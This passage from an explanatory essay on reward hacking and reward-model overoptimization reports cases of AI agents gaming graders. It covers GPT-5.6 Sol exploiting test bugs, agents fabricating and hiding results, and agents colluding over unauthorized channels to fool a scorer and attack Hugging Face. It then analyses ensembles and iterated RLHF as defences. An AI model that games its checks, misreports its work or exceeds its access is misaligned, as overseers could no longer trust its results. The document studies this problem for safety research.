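METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran into the problem in June while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the instructions ruled out. METR detected such cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts.

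| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a reliable measure of the model's ability. It flagged every attempt at several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate as cheating, so excluding those attempts left no data for those tasks. METR also says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

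The pattern extends beyond test scores. According to the AI news site The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, the agents fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, comes closer than any reward-model case to a deliberate search for a grader's flaws. OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. It had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

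Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Many worked on ways to fool that second check, and the attack grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that wanting to understand the scorer was also the most common reason agents gave for joining, and that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

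This behaviour mostly fits what researchers predicted in 2022 for an agent that aims at a high grade. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the others, which an agent maximizing its own score wouldn't do. An OpenAI researcher noted that the developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain this. The agents were also wrong about the second check. A model that reasons about its grader can reason from a mistaken idea of it, and spend days trying to get around a defence that doesn't exist.

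The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and found that these agents made errors. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident shows what these models would do to pass a test, but not that training on rewards caused the behaviour. They do mention that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

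### Why reasoning can make an exploit cheaper

These findings bear on the KL cost of an exploit, which is ln(1/p) nats for an output with base probability p. A model that reasons first can reach the same output x through many different chains of reasoning z, so its probability is a sum:

p(x) = sum over z of p(z) × p(x given z)

A reasonably likely chain of reasoning can make an output much more likely than it would be if the model wrote it directly. Suppose an exploit is a particular script of 100 tokens, and that without reasoning the base policy gives each token a probability of 1 in 100. The script's probability is then 1 in 10^200, and a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of about 460 nats from the base policy. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 the model works out the flaw in its reasoning and then writes each token of the script with probability 0.95. The script's total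 probability is about 6 in a million, and the KL divergence needed to produce it every time falls to 12 nats. This minimum is the same if the KL divergence also counts the reasoning, because the policy only has to favour the transcripts that end in the exploit.

This also matters because reinforcement learning directly strengthens only the outputs the model samples. In a million samples, the model would produce the script about six times with reasoning and never without reasoning.

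An agent that can test its ideas while it works needs even less KL divergence to learn to exploit its grader. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working exploit, an agent that makes 500 attempts in one run succeeds 39% of the time. Always exploiting would then take 0.9 nats instead of 6.9. If agents share discoveries, only one of them needs to succeed. In both cases, much of the search happens inside the sampled output, before the training algorithm changes any weights.

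Gao and colleagues noted that a tiny, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour considerably within a small KL budget. A slightly stronger tendency to think about the grader early in the reasoning would be such a change, because that early reasoning affects everything the model writes afterwards.

All of this is an inference, because none of these studies measured how likely a given exploit was under the base policy with and without reasoning. The gap between the DeepSeek models is consistent with that inference, but reinforcement learning could also have made R1-Zero more likely to use exploits that V3 would have found just as easily.

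### More capable models also have less need to cheat

Capability has a second effect that works in the opposite direction. Suppose that a pass/fail test gives the same reward to honest solutions and exploits. The reweighting formula for KL-penalized training then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays where the base policy left it. The share of passing outputs that are exploits is

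share = p(exploit) / (p(exploit) + p(honest solution))

The table applies this to invented probabilities.

| Model and task | Honest solution | Exploit | Share of passes that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary task | 20% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Strong model, ordinary task | 90% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Strong model, hard task | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Strong model, impossible task | 0% | 1% | 100% |

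The strong model is 100 times more likely than the weak one to find the exploit, but it rarely relies on the exploit in ordinary tasks. On an impossible task, every reward comes from an exploit, however rare the exploit was at first. Exploits may be more common in actual training than in the table, because an exploit that works on one task often works on others, while an honest solution usually has to be found again for each task.

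The experiments broadly agree with this. All 13 of Thaman's models exploited more often on the harder tasks, where successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, at five levels of difficulty each. For most models and puzzles, exploits became more common as difficulty increased. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets in OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmark could not be solved as intended, and they think this drove many agents to look for ways to cheat.

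Some evidence suggests that stronger models exploit less overall. *SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on long projects and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have smaller reward-hacking gaps. Almost all the models did well on the tests they could see, but the weaker ones did much worse on held-out tests. Even the strongest models still had some gap. However, this measure doesn't separate deliberate exploits from code that merely fails to generalize. Stronger models could have smaller gaps because their code generalizes better, while still exploiting some tests deliberately.

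Thaman's results don't suggest that capability alone drives exploitation either. Across the 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is only about 0.26, calculated from the published figures. Claude Opus 4.5 solved slightly more tasks than o3 and never cheated on the standard tasks. The models also differ in training, and the ones trained mainly through reinforcement learning to reason had the highest exploit rates. These are also older models, and METR found a high cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason not to assume the problem is fading.

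The same doubt applies to Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had little effect, and to Rafailov and colleagues' finding that smaller policies relied more on length. Neither group's policies reasoned before answering, and a comparison of two or three sizes could easily miss a threshold like the ones Pan and colleagues saw over a much wider range.

A low exploit rate can also mean that a model has learned to hide its exploits. METR says it would become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. It also credits OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

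### What carries over to learned preference models

A coded grader usually has a few specific weaknesses, such as a missing test or an unprotected file. A model can describe these in words, and developers can fix many of them. In Thaman's benchmark, a set of changes that included better-protected graders and restricted file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly changing how many tasks the models solved.

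Some weaknesses of a reward model are easy to describe, such as a preference for long or confident answers. *HARVE* (2026) used eight public reward models to compare good answers with exploiting ones. In a test that removed the hedges from an answer, one reward model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. A policy that can reason about graders could guess that confident answers score well without seeing the score, or it might learn of the bias from published research. The experiments on beliefs about graders suggest that such knowledge can change what a model does, at least after training that rewards exploits.

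Reasoning matters less for these exploits than for coded ones, though, because the base policy already produces them often. Ordinary training made answers longer and wrong arguments more convincing in policies that showed no sign of reasoning about a grader. A more capable policy would probably find the same exploits sooner, combine them better and use them where they are hardest to notice.

The other weaknesses are arbitrary. Nothing in a prompt suggests that a jumble of foreign words and programming terms will score higher than a good story, so a policy can't work this out by thinking about what people like. Reasoning leaves p about as small as before for these strings, and the KL divergence needed to reach them stays large. Reasoning therefore brings training closer to a worst-case search among exploits that a model can describe, but not among all possible outputs.

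None of the studies of reasoning models above trained a policy against a preference model and checked whether its reasoning mentioned that model's flaws. In ordinary RLHF, a policy also gets no score until it finishes an answer, so it can't test ideas against the score while writing. An agent that could query its own reward model could search for high-scoring strings during a task and copy the best one into its answer. To find even an arbitrary string, it would only have to decide to search. The agents in the July incident went to great lengths to learn about a scorer they couldn't see, so a developer can't safely assume that a capable agent would leave an accessible reward model alone.

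## Do better reward models stop the exploitation or only delay it?

Developers can keep an agent from querying its reward model during a task, but the scores still drive its training, so developers also try to make the scores harder to exploit. These fixes help test the adversary argument, because worst-case and limited searches should respond to them differently. If developers removed the most severe error, a worst-case search would just move to the next most severe one. A limited search finds common errors before rare ones, so removing the common ones should let the gold reward rise for longer and peak higher.

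Partly fixing a reward model wouldn't permanently stop either search method from exploiting it, so a fix is best judged by how much further optimization can go before true quality starts to fall. In the experiments described earlier, larger reward models, more preference data and adversarial retraining all postponed that decline. Developers can also combine several reward models, or keep retraining one on new comparisons.

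### Combining several scores

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job whose outputs are combined. It helps if the models make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of one pretrained network on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. If the k models give an output the scores r₁ to r_k, there are three simple ways to combine them:

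mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalized score = mean − c × (average squared distance of the scores from their mean)

The constant c sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies the formulas to invented scores, with c = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
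| Bad, overrated by one model | 9.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

One badly mistaken reward model is enough to inflate the mean score of the answer it rates highest. The minimum and the variance penalty both reject that answer, but all three formulas still rank the last answer first because they can only correct errors on which the models differ.

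The models' scores also need a common zero point. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so one model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than the others do, and the minimum would exclude it on that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small training term that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

### How far ensembles moved the peak

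Coste and colleagues recreated Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. In some runs they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons, because human annotators disagree about that often.

When best-of-n selected responses by the minimum or the variance-penalized score, gold reward did not decline for any n up to 12,500. It did decline with the mean when the labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, all three methods ended with a higher gold reward than a single reward model did on average, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

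Those tests stopped at 8.4 nats, and the researchers found it hard to observe overoptimization within that range without noisy labels. Suppose a given reward model overrates one in 100 of the base policy's answers. Producing such answers every time takes a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. If the errors of five models were independent, all five would overrate only one answer in 10 billion, and the required divergence would rise to 23 nats. An ensemble could therefore move an exploit well beyond 8.4 nats without removing it. But if one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes every model overrate it, the required divergence stays at 6.9 nats however many models the developers add.

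Reinforcement learning optimized further, and without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance-penalized score only reduced overoptimization. With a penalty of 0.01, performance did not decline over 3,000 training steps or in a longer run of 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid the decline, and that penalty lowered performance considerably.

The flat curve at 10,000 steps is weaker evidence than it looks. A KL-penalized objective has a fixed optimum, the reweighted base policy, so a long run may have settled there. The KL scale is also uncertain. Coste and colleagues plotted most runs up to an estimated KL of 150, using half the mean squared log probability ratio as the estimate. That formula is accurate only for policies that are close together. If they applied it to whole answers, an estimate of 150 would mean a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

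Disagreement among the five reward models is more direct evidence about what training does. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized score. The policy trained on the mean had drifted toward answers that some models overrated and others didn't. Choosing the most accurate single model would not have avoided this, because the policy did not overoptimize the model with the highest validation loss but did overoptimize some with lower losses.

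### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and made more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores diverged on summaries chosen to maximize one model's score. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random draw. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored the same choices 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored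 them 2.35. So the apparent gain was about a quarter smaller when differently pretrained models scored the choices, and models with the same pretraining detected only about half of that overestimate.

Ensembles with varied pretraining worked better for the same reason. Best-of-64 summaries beat the base policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of pretraining seeds.

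For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a separate policy at each of several penalty strengths, so their results show the peak. The table gives the average score that a larger reward model assigned to the dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, different fine-tuning | Ensemble, different pretraining |
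|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the pretraining ensemble, the score peaked higher and at a weaker penalty, but it still declined as the penalty weakened further. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the single model's score had started to fall at the weakest penalty tested, 0.01, while the pretraining ensemble's was still improving. Any decline for the ensemble would have come at a weaker penalty than those tested.

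Even inside that range, the evaluator may have missed some of the damage, because this larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare the answers, more of the win rates fell as KL divergence grew.

They also found five habits that their ensembles did not prevent. Dialogue policies wrote lists, Reddit summaries became longer and copied more from the post, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In the training data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. After training with a penalty of 0.05, lists appeared in roughly half of the policy's answers, for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

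The reweighting formula shows how little error this requires. Suppose the base policy also used lists 8% of the time. Raising that to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, which requires a score advantage of 0.05 × ln 11.5, or about 0.12 points. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 0.12 points means a 53% chance of being preferred. An error of that size is hard to see in a preference dataset, and a variance penalty can't detect it if every model in the ensemble makes it. The shift from 8% to 50% adds only about 0.6 nats of KL divergence.

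These remaining errors look more like the result of a limited search than a worst-case one. After the ensemble cancelled some of the errors specific to single models, the policies overused common habits that all five models slightly overrated, rather than producing bizarre text that all five wrongly scored highly.

### How much pessimism adds

The minimum and the variance-penalized score are forms of pessimistic scoring, which gives an output a low score when its quality is in doubt. If the pessimistic score never exceeds the true quality of any output, the policy's average quality is at least its average pessimistic score. Raising that average score to 0.5 would ensure an average gold reward of at least 0.5, however hard the policy was optimized. But this guarantee requires a true lower bound, and the minimum of five models isn't one when all five overrate an answer.

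Pessimism helped when the individual reward models were poor. With 7-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, Coste and colleagues compared policies trained against ensembles with policies trained against single models. Policies trained on the ensemble's mean score won 50.8% of the comparisons, no better than chance, while those trained on its minimum won 57.9% and those trained on its variance-penalized score won 59.0%.

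Eisenstein and colleagues found that the formula for combining an ensemble's scores mattered much less than the choice of models. With their smallest pretraining ensemble, the best-of-64 summaries won 72.1% of the time under the mean and 72.7% under the minimum. With the largest, they won 90.0% under the mean and 88.3% under the minimum. A pessimistic score also marks down good answers that happen to be unusual.

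### Retraining on fresh comparisons

New comparisons can supply information that the existing preference data lack, which an ensemble can't do. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model, optimize against it and repeat. If half of the policy's answers have become lists, the next batch of comparisons will contain many pairs in which only one answer is a list, and people's choices will show whether they like the change.

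Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. In one round, a policy that moves a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, gains

d(α − β ln d)

Now split the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model for each. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so retraining adds βd ln k to the gold reward. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining does nothing about the losses captured by α, such as the selection of lucky errors.

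The derivation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, as they would if each round moved the policy further in the same direction. Setting the slope of the total gold reward to zero puts the peak at d = k × exp(α/β − 1). The distance at the peak and the best gold reward therefore both grow in proportion to the number of rounds, k, and the KL divergence at the peak grows in proportion to k². The table applies this to the coefficients from the earlier invented example, α = 0.45 and β = 0.18.

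| Rounds | Gold reward at 20 nats | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 20 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 321 | 3.23 |

Taken literally, the formula implies that retraining often enough gives unlimited improvement, because its curve is unrealistically steep at the start. Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and left it to others to find that number.

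Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then trained the policy for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty.

The best method restarted from the base policy each round and trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvement flattened after about three rounds. Retraining delayed and reduced the decline in gold reward, but some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method tested.

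Part of the benefit came from having more data, since the pooled set grew with each round. But reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, or on a sample of constant size, also prevented the collapse, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

The flattening roughly matches the logarithm in the formula. At a fixed distance, half of the formula's total gain over four rounds comes in the second round, 29% in the third and 21% in the fourth. However, the successful runs restarted from the base policy each round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. The runs that did continue overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth.

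This result doesn't clearly refute the formula, because every round ran for its full 6,000 steps instead of covering a fraction of a fixed distance, and the formula predicts a loss for any round that goes too far past its peak. The experiment suggests that retraining works best if developers stop each round early or return to the base policy, because a damaged policy is hard to repair.

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues gives some support to FAR.AI's critics, who expected regular feedback to keep a reward model accurate enough. A modest number of new comparisons per round prevented a collapse without correcting every possible error.

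Their labels, though, came from the gold model, which is right by definition. If people can't tell that a persuasive answer is false, fresh comparisons will teach the new reward model to favour it again. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators and policies trained together often come to share blind spots instead of eliminating them. The policies in all three studies were also small and did not reason before answering, so the results don't cover a model that tries to work out its grader's flaws.

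### Averaging the models themselves

An ensemble of five reward models runs five networks on every output. Developers can save computing power by having the models share most of a network. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a combined reward model, cites a comparison of two ways to do this. Ensembles whose members each had small trainable adjustments throughout the network (LoRA) resisted exploitation better than ensembles whose members differed only in the final scoring layer.

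Weight averaging merges several trained reward models into one by averaging each parameter across them, then runs the resulting network once per output. The method suits models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so it can't use the differences in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found little difference between methods, although earlier work had found weight averaging better than an ensemble. All the methods performed about equally up to roughly 50 nats. Beyond that, averaging was no better overall than using the latest reward model alone, and it did worse than a single model trained on the pooled comparisons. This is a harder test than the usual one because the averaged models had learned from answers by different policies.

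The size of the reward models mattered more. With 160-million-parameter reward models instead of 70-million-parameter ones, the mean and minimum ensembles came close to the pooled-data method by the fourth round.

### Adding a reward that can be checked

On some tasks, developers can add a checkable reward, such as a bonus for a correct final answer, to the learned score. In the earlier example with a good answer scoring 2 and an exploit scoring 5, the exploit took 99.4% of the policy's outputs at a penalty strength of 0.25. If a check adds 4 points to the good answer and nothing to the exploit, the exploit's share should fall to about 0.002% under the reweighting formula. If the exploit also passes the check, both scores rise by 4 points and its share should stay at 99.4%.

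A check on the final answer would therefore remove exploits such as the one-sentence openers that policies learned to submit in place of solutions. It would not remove padding or flattery around a correct answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier that checks only the result gives a careful derivation and a fabricated one the same reward. Many qualities that people compare, such as tone or usefulness, have no such check.

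The prediction also depends on the size of the bonus. If the check added only 1 point, the good answer would score 3, and the exploit would still make up about 75% of the outputs. The ensemble and retraining experiments above optimized only learned scores, so they don't show how far a checkable reward would move the peak in practice.
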